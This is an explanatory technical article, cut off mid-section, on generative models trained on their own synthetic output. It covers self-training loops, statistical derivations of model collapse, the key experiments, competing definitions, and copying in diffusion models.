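# Training generative models on their own output, and the features those models learn

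## Generative models, training on their own output, and internal features

A generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, learns a probability distribution from data and can draw new samples from it. These samples have the same form as the training data, so a developer can add them to the training set of the same model or the next one. Many now do. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) calls synthetic data, meaning training data that a model produced, a standard component in training large language models. Repeating the practice can degrade a model badly over time, which the literature calls model collapse, but it can also leave the model much as it was or improve it.

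### Fitting a distribution and sampling from it

A generative model is trained on a dataset $x_1,\dots,x_N$ from an unknown distribution $p_{\text{data}}$, such as the photographs people take or the sentences they write. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a network until the distribution it defines, $p_\theta$, is close to $p_{\text{data}}$. Sampling means drawing new items from $p_\theta$. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, contrast generative models with discriminative models, which learn only $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of a label $y$ given an input $x$. A discriminative model can classify a picture as a cat or a dog but can't generate new pictures of either.

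Because the dataset is finite and the network has limited flexibility, $p_\theta$ never matches $p_{\text{data}}$ exactly. The model's samples are drawn from $p_\theta$, so their distribution has the same errors.

Families of generative models differ in how they represent $p_\theta$ and in which part of the system, called the generative component, produces the output.

**Language models** work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model assigns a probability to a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it:

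$$p_\theta(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

At each position the network computes a score, or logit, $z_k$ for every token $k$ in a vocabulary of $M$ tokens. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, with a setting $\gamma$, the temperature, that the user chooses:

$$p(k)=\frac{\exp(z_k/\gamma)}{\sum_{i=1}^{M}\exp(z_i/\gamma)}$$

The system generates text by drawing one token from these probabilities, appending it to the text and running the network again. Training raises the log-probability of the token that came next in the data. Every prediction uses the whole network, so the whole network is the generative component.

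Temperature changes the generated data without changing the model. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature $\gamma=1$, they have probabilities of roughly 0.99 and 0.01 at $\gamma=0.5$, and 0.75 and 0.25 at $\gamma=2$. Text sampled at low temperature therefore contains fewer rare continuations than the model's own distribution would give, even before any retraining. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens at each position and removes the rest.

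**Diffusion models**, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, learn to remove noise. A fixed forward process, $q(x_t\mid x_{t-1})$, repeatedly adds a little Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to a training image until only noise remains. The generative component, a network called the denoiser, learns to reverse these steps, $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)$. To make a new image, the system starts from random noise and applies the denoiser many times, first to almost pure noise and finally to a nearly finished image.

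**Variational autoencoders (VAEs)** have two networks. The encoder maps an item $x$ to a distribution $q_\phi(z\mid x)$ over a short vector $z$, and the decoder maps $z$ back to a distribution over items. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the data:

$$\log p_\theta(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

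The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the encoder's distribution differs from a simple prior $p(z)$. Training keeps the two distributions close, so afterwards the decoder can generate data without the encoder, using a $z$ drawn from the prior.

**Generative adversarial networks (GANs)** also turn a random vector $z$ into an item, through a network $G$ called the generator, but no likelihood appears anywhere in the training. A second network, the discriminator $D$, estimates the probability that an item is real, and the two train against each other over a single quantity:

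$$V=\mathbb{E}_{\text{real }x}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log(1-D(G(z)))\big]$$

Training pushes the discriminator to increase $V$ by rating real items high and generated ones low, and pushes the generator to decrease $V$. A GAN defines its distribution only through its samples, so one can't directly look up the probability it assigns to a given picture.

### One round of a self-training loop

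A self-training loop is a cycle in which a model generates data and it or its successor trains on that data. Each pass through the cycle is a round. Many loops add a selection step between generating and training.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) describe a loop with all of these steps, called ReST-EM. The model samples many solutions to each problem in a set of mathematics or programming problems. An automatic check gives a solution $y$ to problem $x$ the reward $r(x,y)=1$ if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The team discards the wrong solutions and fine-tunes the original model on the correct ones, and the fine-tuned model generates the solutions for the next round. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained model, usually on narrower data. The verifier is whatever accepts, rejects or scores the samples. Here it is a program, but it can also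 be a person, the generating model itself, or a reward model, which is a network that predicts how people would rate an output.

In terms of distributions, selection replaces the model's $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ with

$$q(y\mid x)\;\propto\;r(x,y)\,p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

and training fits the next model to $q$. Correct solutions keep their frequencies relative to one another, and incorrect ones go to zero. A solution that the model never samples cannot enter the training set, however good it is.

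Developers can also mix real data back in. Xie and Hu write the training data of round $t$ as

$$\mathcal{D}_t=(1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{D}_0+\lambda_t\,p_{\theta_t}$$

where $\mathcal{D}_0$ is the human data distribution and $\lambda_t$ is the synthetic share. At $\lambda_t=1$ the real data has gone entirely. Movement of the model's distribution away from the original data over rounds is drift, whatever its direction.

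### Four practices that share a name

People use "training on its own output" for several different things, and a finding about one does not automatically hold for the others.

In the simplest case, each round trains a new network from scratch on data generated by the previous one, sometimes with real data added. No weights are copied, so the old network can influence the new one only through the samples it generates. A messier version of this happens when a company trains a new model on web text that older models helped to write.

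Fine-tuning a model on its own output is a different procedure, because the weights carry over as well. How much of each round stays in the weights depends on which model the next round starts from. ReST continues from the previous round's model. ReST-EM, which Singh and colleagues built on ReST, also generates and selects data in each round, but it fine-tunes the base model on the newest data every time, which limits both drift and overfitting to the task.

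Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts looks less like self-training, but the data come from the same place. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, had a language model produce 16 attempts at each question and scored them by rule. Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, then receives an advantage relative to its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

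Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and four of the 16 attempts are correct. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about $+1.73$ and each wrong one about $-0.58$. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, so it also uses the failures, which ReST-EM discards. Singh and colleagues also point out that standard reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the latest version of the model, while their method takes a whole round of samples from one frozen version. The two approaches are still closely related. For the first small step on fresh samples, with the same 0/1 reward and no normalisation, their objectives have the same gradient, so they push the parameters in the same direction.

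In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a different model, the teacher. The student can gain abilities it never had, because the teacher may be larger or better trained. This is the main reason to separate distillation from the other methods, since a student's improvement is weak evidence about whether a model can improve by training on its own samples.

Real systems combine these methods. The pipeline in *DeepSeek-R1* runs reinforcement learning, fine-tunes on selected outputs of the resulting model, then runs reinforcement learning again. DeepSeek also distilled the finished model into several smaller ones. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that the fine-tuning step between the two reinforcement learning stages used about 800,000 samples, including some unrelated to reasoning.

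Much use of synthetic data in pretraining (the first and longest phase of training, on general text) is closer to distillation than to training a model on its own output. In the default setup of Niklaus and colleagues, a small open model, Gemma 3 1B, rewrites web pages in formats such as tables, tutorials or mathematics problems. A different model is then trained from scratch on equal parts rewritten and original text.

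In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) describe an intermediate case, in which the model being trained influences its synthetic data but does not write any of it. They pretrain the model until its loss on held-out reference text stops falling. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust separate generator models, which rephrase or reformat the human documents. One of the rewards favours text that the current model can still learn from. The generators write a new batch, which is added to the training set, and pretraining resumes.

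Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define self-improvement broadly enough to cover most of this. They allow outside teachers, verifiers and reward models, provided the loop runs without continuous human supervision. This is reasonable for a survey, but it means readers can't tell from a claim of self-improvement where the new information came from.

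### Why developers train on generated data

One reason to train models on their own output is that human text is limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecasts when training sets will exhaust it, and was later revised with estimates for 2024. The researchers estimated that the indexed web held around 510 trillion tokens (a token is about 0.8 of an English word), with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The largest training sets then held around 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Allowing for text too low in quality to use and for repeated passes over the rest, they expected training sets to match the usable stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. This extrapolation assumes that the growth trend continues.

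Yu and Xiong express the shortage as a ratio,

$$\alpha=\frac{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{org}}|}{D^*(C)}$$

of the human text available to the amount that would be optimal for a computing budget $C$. Above 1, computing power is the constraint, and below 1, data is. They put the next generation of frontier models at around 10%. Developers can train on the same text repeatedly, but the gains shrink after about four passes, so they rewrite it instead. The two trillion tokens of rephrased text in the corpus Nemotron-CC, which Niklaus and colleagues cite, give an idea of the scale. *It's All Training* (2026) takes the approach to its end point with SYNTH, an open pretraining corpus that is synthetic throughout and grows out of some 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

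Expert solutions to hard problems are also expensive, and Yang and colleagues add that human feedback may stop being informative where models approach or pass human ability. In mathematics and programming, though, checking a solution is far easier than producing one. A program can compare a final answer with the known one, or run code against test cases, so a developer who has the problems can generate thousands of solutions and keep those that pass. Singh and colleagues chose their two training sets, of 7,500 mathematics problems and 2,342 programming problems, because solutions to them can be checked this way. But checking the final answer does not test the reasoning that led to it.

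Some developers train on generated text unintentionally, because the web contains it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much training text. After correcting for AI detectors' errors, they estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The estimate for English-only pages was 32.8%.

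In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center reported a much lower share for English-language pages in July 2026, 10% overall and over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used the same archive and one of the same detectors, but reported the share of pages it flagged without correcting for its errors. Differences in method presumably explain much of the gap, but a threefold disagreement about English pages is still a reason not to rely heavily on either figure. Both figures also count pages rather than words, and developers filter web text heavily before training, so neither gives the synthetic share of any actual training set.

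### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in numbers, transforms them and hands the result to the next. The vector of numbers that the network computes at a given layer for a given input is an activation. Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, keep one running vector for each token position, the residual stream, and each layer adds its result to it:

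$$h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream before layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ is what that layer computes. The formula leaves out the earlier positions that attention also draws on. After the last layer, a final transformation turns the stream into the logits $z_k$ of the softmax, so anything that affects the choice of the next token must reach the residual stream at that position by then. Denoisers, decoders and GAN generators also have activations, and a denoiser computes a new set at every denoising step.

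Researchers try to break a network's activations down into features, which are properties the network represents internally, using tools such as a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder. A loop that trains models on generated output can preserve or spread only what the generative component represents, and only to the extent that it reaches the samples.

This section covers how a model's distribution changes when it or its successor trains on its samples, and how that change depends on the way developers mix and select the data. It also covers what interpretability research, the study of what networks compute internally, has found inside the generative component, and how reliable those findings are. Some experiments combine these topics by tracking particular features and traits from one model, through the data it generates, into the next.

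## How refitting a model to its own samples loses information

In the simplest self-training loop, each round fits a new model to $n$ samples from the previous model and discards all older data, including the real data. The models drift even if every fit is as good as the samples allow, because a finite sample almost never matches the distribution it came from exactly, and the next model has nothing else to learn from. The rate of loss is easy to derive for two simple models, a table of frequencies and a Gaussian.

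### A table of frequencies

Suppose the model is a list of words with a probability for each. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, picks the parameters that make the data most probable, which here means setting each word's probability to its share of the sample. A word with probability 0.001 is absent from 1,000 independent draws with probability

$$(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.37$$

If the item is absent from the sample, the refitted table gives it probability zero, and no later round can bring it back. It can also survive the first round and disappear in a later one. Overall, the chance that it is gone by the tenth round is about 84%.

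Common words are also at risk, only more slowly. One way to measure the diversity of the table is the probability that two independent draws give different words, $H=1-\sum_i p_i^2$. In a sample of $n$, the share $\hat p_i$ of word $i$ has mean $p_i$ and variance $p_i(1-p_i)/n$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \hat p_i^2\Big]=\sum_i p_i^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)=\sum_i p_i^2+\frac{H}{n}$$

and therefore

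$$\mathbb{E}[H_{t+1}\mid H_t]=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)H_t$$

Expected diversity shrinks by the same factor every round until one word remains. Sampling favours no word, so the expected probability of each word stays at its original value $q$ throughout. At the end that probability is either 1 or 0, which means the word is the survivor with probability $q$ and lost with probability $1-q$. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023) pointed this out in *The Curse of Recursion*, the preprint that named model collapse. (An earlier version called it "model dementia".)

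$H$ says little about rare words, though, because common ones dominate the sum. With a million draws per round, $H$ loses a millionth of its value each time, yet a word expected once in those million draws still has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out the rate for individual words. If a word occurs $\lambda$ times in the original corpus, then

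$$\Pr(\text{still present after } t \text{ rounds})\;\ge\;1-e^{-\lambda/t}$$

A word with 1,000 occurrences thus has at least a 63% chance of lasting 1,000 rounds, and the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to its count. They checked the result on n-gram models (frequency tables for short word sequences) built from Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and generated a million tokens per round. The number of distinct tokens left after each round stayed close to their bounds, although the proof covers only single words.

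### A Gaussian

A one-dimensional Gaussian has a mean and a variance. Maximum likelihood sets the variance to the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Since the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, this estimate is slightly too low on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2]=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\sigma^2$$

With $n=100$ the expected variance falls by 1% a round, and after 100 rounds about 37% of it is left.

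Statisticians usually remove this bias by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$. The expected variance then stays constant forever, so one might think the problem solved. But almost every individual run still shrinks towards zero. The errors multiply from round to round, $\sigma^2_{t+1}=\sigma^2_t R_t$, where $R_t$ is a random factor with mean 1. Suppose $R_t$ were 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance. Its mean is 1, but one rise and one fall leave $1.5\times0.5=0.75$ of the starting value. The real factor stays much closer to 1, but its logarithm still has a negative mean, of about $-1/(n-1)$, so the typical (median) variance after $t$ rounds is roughly

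$$\sigma_0^2\,e^{-t/(n-1)}$$

For $n=100$, the typical run has 36% of its original variance after 100 rounds, while the mean across runs is still 100% because a few runs have very large variance. The biased estimate also shrinks the variance on average, which brings the typical run down to about 13%.

Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, simulated this 10,000 times, starting from a variance of 1 and drawing 100 samples a round. (They treated the mean as known, so dividing by $n$ was already unbiased.) After 100 rounds, about 10% of the runs had a variance below 0.05. After 500 rounds, over 70% did, but the largest variance exceeded 10,000. They argue that the average over many runs is a poor guide for developers, who can afford to train a large model through the loop only once. This seems right, and it means you can't tell what will probably happen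 just from a proof that the average error grows.

The mean of the Gaussian also moves in each round, by a random step of typical size $\sigma_t/\sqrt n$. The steps shrink as $\sigma_t$ shrinks, so the mean in each run settles on some value, almost never the original one. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved a version for any number of dimensions in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, the *Nature* paper that grew out of the preprint. Even if the original data aren't Gaussian, with unbiased estimates and a fixed sample size the variance goes to zero with probability 1, and the expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance from the original distribution grows without limit. For one-dimensional Gaussians, this squared distance is the sum of the squared differences in mean and standard deviation.

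That theorem gives no timetable. Suresh and colleagues supply one:

$$\Pr(\sigma_t>\epsilon)\;\le\;\frac{\sigma_0}{\epsilon}\exp\Big(-\frac{t}{4n-1}\Big)$$

With $n=100$ samples a round, the bound guarantees with 95% probability that the standard deviation is below a tenth of its starting value by about round 2,100. A typical run gets there after about 460 rounds. With a million samples a round, the same guarantee holds only after 21 million rounds. They conclude that forgetting is slow when samples are large and the fitting is close to maximum likelihood.

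### Bias, limited models and low temperature

Both derivations assume that the model can represent its data perfectly and that the fitting method finds the best parameters. Real networks fall short on both counts. The preprint listed two sources of error and the *Nature* paper split them into three:

- Statistical error comes from the finite sample. Shumailov and colleagues treat it as the main one, and it disappears as the sample grows.
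- Expressivity error arises when no setting of the model's parameters matches the data. Their example is a single Gaussian fitted to a mixture of two. With infinite samples and perfect training, this does its damage in the first round only, since the second model can represent whatever the first one produces.
- Approximation error comes from the training procedure, such as the choice of objective or a preference of gradient descent for certain solutions. It would remain with infinite data and a perfectly flexible model.

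The last of these can matter more over many rounds than its size in any one round suggests. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of estimating a Gaussian's mean from 200 samples per round. One averaged only the first 100 samples. The other averaged all 200 but added a constant offset of $1/\sqrt{200}$ to every coordinate. Both have the same expected squared error in a single round. Over 100 rounds, the offsets add up to about 7 per coordinate, while the first method's random errors partly cancel, typically leaving its estimate about 1 away from the original mean in each coordinate. A training procedure that errs in the same direction each time is therefore much worse over many rounds than an equally inaccurate one that errs at random.

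Sampling at a low temperature also introduces a consistent error, but developers do it on purpose to get cleaner text. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between two tokens, so the 9 to 1 odds in the earlier example become 81 to 1. If the next model learns these odds perfectly and samples at the same temperature, they become 6,561 to 1. After two rounds the rarer token has almost disappeared, and a larger sample would not have prevented this. For a Gaussian, the equivalent operation multiplies the variance by the temperature $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.9$, about 35% of the variance remains after ten rounds. Finite sampling with $n=100$ and maximum likelihood takes about 100 rounds to produce the same expected loss.

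### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on three kinds of model. Two of the experiments kept no real data after the first round.

The first experiment used a Gaussian mixture model, a weighted sum of Gaussians, fitted to points from two artificial clusters. The team drew 1,000 samples in each round. By round 50 the model clearly misrepresented the original clusters, and by round 2,000 it had almost no variance left. In the second experiment, the team trained a series of variational autoencoders on images of handwritten digits, with each new model trained on images from the previous model's decoder. By round 20 the images looked like blends of all the digits. When the team passed the later images through the original encoder, it mapped them closer and closer to the centre of its latent distribution, so the tails were disappearing there as well.

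The language-model experiment has drawn the most attention and is the hardest to interpret. It used OPT-125m, a model from Meta with 125 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The team fine-tuned it on Wikitext-2, cut into blocks of 64 tokens. For each block, the fine-tuned model wrote the next 64 tokens, which gave a synthetic dataset as large as the original. The team used that dataset for the next round of fine-tuning, continued this way for nine rounds, and repeated the whole experiment five times.

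Shumailov and colleagues measured perplexity on real test text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning OPT-125m on real text lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. Training on generated text with no real data kept raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. When each round included a random 10% of the original data, they found only minor degradation. The runs that kept real data also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the real data.

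A loss of 20 to 28 points is large, but it leaves the model far better than it was before any fine-tuning, so the 2023 preprint reported only early signs of collapse in fine-tuned language models. The *Nature* paper states more firmly that collapse occurs, because text to which the original model assigns very high probability accumulates over the rounds. It adds that the theory mostly concerns infinitely many rounds, while the experiments ran for only a few. The samples had still become strange by round nine, when a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

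Two features of the design make it a weak test of the sampling argument in particular. First, the team generated text with five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and so favours probable text. Like a low temperature, this narrows the data even without finite sampling. The team also penalised repetition during generation, to check whether the repetitive phrases in such text caused the damage. Perplexity then doubled compared with the original, so repetition alone doesn't explain the damage, but the check doesn't show how much beam search contributed.

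Second, by their description, the prompts came from the original dataset in every round, so real text kept influencing the synthetic data even when the training set contained none. This probably made the information loss smaller than in a loop that runs entirely on generated text.

Later models also generated some text that the first model would almost never produce. This doesn't fit the frequency-table picture, because refitting a table to its own samples can remove items but not add them. These samples must come from errors introduced by the network and its training, so drift in large networks can add wrong material as well as remove rare material.

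### Drawing more samples each round

If finite samples cause the loss, larger ones should slow it. For a Gaussian with known variance 1, Xu and colleagues give the expected squared error of the mean after $T$ rounds as

$$\frac1n+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{1}{n_t}$$

where $n$ is the number of real samples and $n_t$ the number of synthetic ones in round $t$. The first term is the error of the fit to real data, and each synthetic round adds its own. Working out the sum for four schedules gives:

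| Synthetic samples in round $t$ | Squared error after 2,000 rounds | Squared error in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | $2{,}000/n$ | unbounded |
| $t\,n$ | about $9.2/n$ | unbounded |
| $t^{1.1}n$ | about $6.9/n$ | about $11.6/n$ |
| $2^t n$ | $2/n$ | $2/n$ |

Shumailov and colleagues had found in the preprint that the sample must grow faster than linearly to keep the error finite. Xu and colleagues extend this result to many other models with a fixed number of parameters, provided the estimates are unbiased or nearly so. The exact threshold seems to matter little in practice, since in the table linear growth does almost as well after 2,000 rounds as the slightly faster schedule, although only the faster schedule keeps the error finite in the limit.

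They also ran simulations with a constant sample size and with the $t^{1.1}$ schedule, for three distributions and 2,000 rounds. The error kept rising with the constant size and levelled off with the growing one. A 25-round test on housing data from the 1990 US census, using a simple statistical model for tables of numbers, showed the same pattern. But by round 2,000 the $t^{1.1}$ schedule needs over 4,000 times as many samples as the original dataset had.

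Bias increases the required sample size further. Suppose the bias in each round shrinks with the sample size as $n^{-\rho}$. If $\rho$ is at least 1, any growth faster than linear is enough. If $\rho$ is less than 1, the sample must grow faster than $t^{1/\rho}$, which for $\rho=1/2$ means faster than the square of the round number. If the bias doesn't shrink at all, no growth rate is enough. This is the case for low-temperature sampling, which narrows the distribution by the same amount however many samples one draws.

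Increasing the sample size from one round to the next also limits the damage without preventing it. For the Gaussian mean, Xu and colleagues prove that the final estimate has at most a one-half chance of being closer to the truth than the original fit, whatever the schedule of sample sizes. A model's samples contain no new evidence about the real distribution, so any improvement in this setting is luck. Developers can avoid some of the loss by keeping older data instead of replacing it, as in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024).

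### From toy models to large networks

A large network can regenerate a sentence that dropped out of an earlier round's sample, which the derivation above shows is impossible for a frequency table. The softmax never assigns a token a probability of exactly zero, and because the network has learned how words combine, it can write sentences that weren't in its training set.

Shumailov and colleagues answer that computers store numbers with limited precision, so a network has only finitely many possible parameter settings. The loop is then a random walk over a finite set of models and must eventually get stuck in one that always produces the same output, if the network can represent such a model. This holds in the limit, but it's unclear what it implies for ten or a hundred rounds. In the preprint's appendix, they concede that fitting errors may prevent this collapse, and that one can't calculate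 the time to collapse without knowing the fitting procedure.

*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) offers an account that applies to any type of model. It defines forgetting so that any change in a model's predictions from training on its own output counts, whether harmful or harmless. Degradation then follows for every network, but only by definition, and the paper itself calls the explanation tautological. The paper gives no rate at which anything useful is lost.

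However, the ability to generalise doesn't restore the missing information. Each model learns about the original data only through its predecessor's samples, plus whatever assumptions its architecture and training build in. If a regional word disappears from those samples, a network might still be able to spell it, but the samples contain no evidence of who uses it or how often. The network has to estimate both without that evidence, and if every network in the chain errs in the same direction, the errors add up like the constant offset in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Generalisation should slow some losses and speed up others, and we can't determine from the toy models which effect will dominate.

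How far a network generalises also varies. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) reports a finding by Gu and colleagues that the exact optimum of the standard training objective for diffusion models can only reproduce training images. A perfectly trained denoiser would therefore behave like a frequency table. Real denoisers avoid this by falling short of the optimum, to a degree that depends on dataset size and model configuration.

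The dependence on counts seems the result most likely to carry over. If sampling error is the only problem, training sets of trillions of tokens make the overall loss of variance negligible over any realistic number of rounds, but rare material can still disappear. If we treat a fact as a single item in a frequency table, and the original corpus mentions it five times, it has about a 42% chance of vanishing within ten rounds of full replacement with samples of the same size. That chance is practically the same whether the corpus holds a million items or ten trillion. A network that can infer the fact from related ones will keep it longer, but it can't infer an isolated fact, such as an obscure person's date of birth.

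## What counts as model collapse and how it is measured

Researchers disagree about how much information must be lost before a model counts as collapsed, and this explains some of their disputes about whether a training loop leads to collapse. For example, a word-frequency table that has lost one rare word and a table that has shrunk to a single word have both lost information, but most people would say that only the second has collapsed.

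### Eight definitions

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, went through 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions in use. Many of the papers never stated one, and some moved between several. Several definitions rely on population risk, the model's expected loss on real data:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x))\big]$$

Here $P$ is the real distribution and $\ell$ is the loss. For a language model, the logarithm of perplexity on real test text estimates the population risk. Tail risk is the average loss over rare data only. It can rise a lot while population risk hardly changes, because rare data have little weight in the overall average.

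A loop built on linear regression shows how the definitions come apart. It starts with real outputs $y=X\beta+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has a known size. Each round fits $\beta$ by least squares, then generates new outputs at the same inputs from the fitted line plus fresh noise. If the next fit uses only the newest outputs, it adds an independent error to the previous estimate:

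$$\hat\beta_{t+1}=\hat\beta_t+(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\varepsilon_t$$

The expected squared error therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, without limit. But the outputs scatter around the line as widely in round 1,000 as in round 1, since the loop adds the same amount of noise each time. If each fit uses all the data so far, including the real data, the expected error levels off at $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times that of the first fit. Schaeffer and colleagues judge the two versions of the loop as follows:

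| Collapse means that ... | Newest data only | All data kept |
|---|---|---|
| error on real data rises catastrophically | yes | no |
| error on real data rises at all | yes | yes |
| error on real data rises without limit | yes | no |
| variance shrinks towards zero | no | no |
| error falls with more data at a different rate than it would with real data | yes | yes |
| distinct clusters of real data (modes) vanish or merge | no | no |
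| rare real data (the tails) vanish | no | no |
| the model produces data that the real distribution doesn't support | no | no |

So the first version has collapsed by four definitions and the second by two. The bottom "no" for the newest-data loop is debatable, because once the fitted line has drifted far enough, nearly every point it generates would have been extremely implausible in the original data, although Gaussian noise never makes a point strictly impossible. "Catastrophically" is also vague, and papers that use the word often set no threshold.

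Researchers have disagreed about real networks in the same way. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a GAN on photographs of faces in a loop that kept its older data. They measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated and real images using features an image classifier computes; lower is better. The FID doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, looked at the same figure and concluded that keeping the data had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

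A single paper can also switch definitions. The 2023 preprint by Shumailov and colleagues defines early collapse as the loss of the tails and late collapse as the merging of modes into a distribution unlike the original. Its Gaussian theorem, however, concerns an expected distance that grows without limit, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the shrinking variance doesn't cause this growth. In one dimension, with unbiased estimates, the expected squared distance after $t$ fits is

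$$\underbrace{\frac{t\,\sigma_0^2}{n}}_{\text{from the mean}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma_t-\sigma_0)^2\big]}_{\text{at most }2\sigma_0^2}$$

With $n=100$, the mean contributes $10\sigma_0^2$ after 1,000 rounds, and the standard deviation can never contribute more than $2\sigma_0^2$. Even the growth in the mean's contribution comes from a few extreme runs. The theorem is correct, but the failure it describes is different from the loss of diversity, which also occurs.

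Because averages over many runs can mislead, Xu and colleagues define collapse by its probability in a single run. A loop collapses if, for some $\delta>0$,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\lim_{T\to\infty}\Pr\big(\|\hat\theta_T-\theta^\star\|\ge\delta\big)=1$$

where $\theta^\star$ are the true parameters and $\hat\theta_T$ the estimates after $T$ rounds. In words, however large the samples, the estimates will almost certainly end up at least $\delta$ from the truth if the loop runs long enough. But $\delta$ can be very small, so a loop can meet the definition without any harm that a user would notice, and the limit over $T$ says nothing about how soon it happens.

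None of these has become standard. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also describes the field as lacking a general definition, and discusses a further sense, "knowledge collapse", meaning a continuous narrowing of the ideas in circulation.

The definition of model collapse affects how soon it happens as well as whether it happens. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate how long a frequency table takes to shrink to one item. The time grows with the number of samples per round, so with a quadrillion tokens of public text, they think people could train trillions of models before noticing. Rare words, though, can disappear within a few rounds, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept this kind of loss as a real threat. They forecast that large-scale pretraining, where synthetic text is added to real text instead of replacing it, will lose some tails and modes,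 but that error on real data won't diverge. They suggest that researchers report a "model collapse profile" that lists each kind of damage separately, which seems more useful than arguing over the word.

### Mode collapse, forgetting and repeated regeneration

Mode collapse is an older term for when a model produces only a few of the kinds of item in its training data. Researchers first noticed it in GANs, where it can happen in one training run on entirely real data. The generator finds a few outputs that fool the discriminator and produces little else. Fine-tuning can narrow a language model's outputs in a similar way, so a self-training loop is one of several causes of mode collapse.

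Catastrophic forgetting happens when a network learns a new task and the training overwrites what it knew about earlier ones. Xie and Hu separate it from model collapse by its cause: interference between tasks in one case, recursion on generated data in the other. They associate forgetting mainly with discriminative models. But fine-tuning a language model on narrow text can also make it forget, so a loop that fine-tunes on its own output could get worse for both reasons at once. To tell them apart, one needs a control run that trains for just as long on real data. (Neural collapse, despite its name, is a regular and often useful arrangement of a classifier's last-layer activations late in training.)

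*Anchored or Drifting* repeatedly feeds models their own output without training them. A diffusion model adds some noise to an image, denoises it, and repeats the process on the result. A language model continues a passage, and the window of text it sees moves forward until none of the original is left. Because the weights never change, any drift is in the individual sample, not in the model's distribution.

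How far a sample drifts depends on whether the model trained on it. In a test with small denoisers, images from outside the training set moved 1.5 to 2 times as far over 40 repetitions as training images did, and over 90% of the outside images ended up closer to the training set than they started. The researchers use this difference to detect whether a given item was in the training data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, adding the path of the drift to existing detection methods improved them in 118 of 122 combinations of method and model. So text or images that deteriorate under repeated regeneration aren't evidence of model collapse, because a stable model can produce the same effect.

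### Image models that begin to copy

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* that variance shrinks too slowly to explain how quickly generated images lose their diversity. They trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. In each round, they trained a new denoiser from scratch using only images generated by the previous model. They ran six versions of the experiment, starting with between 1,024 and 32,768 real images.

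To measure copying, they used a generalisation score, the average distance from each generated image to its nearest training image:

$$\mathrm{GS}(n)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal G_n|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal G_n}\;\min_{z\in\mathcal D_n}\kappa(x,z)$$

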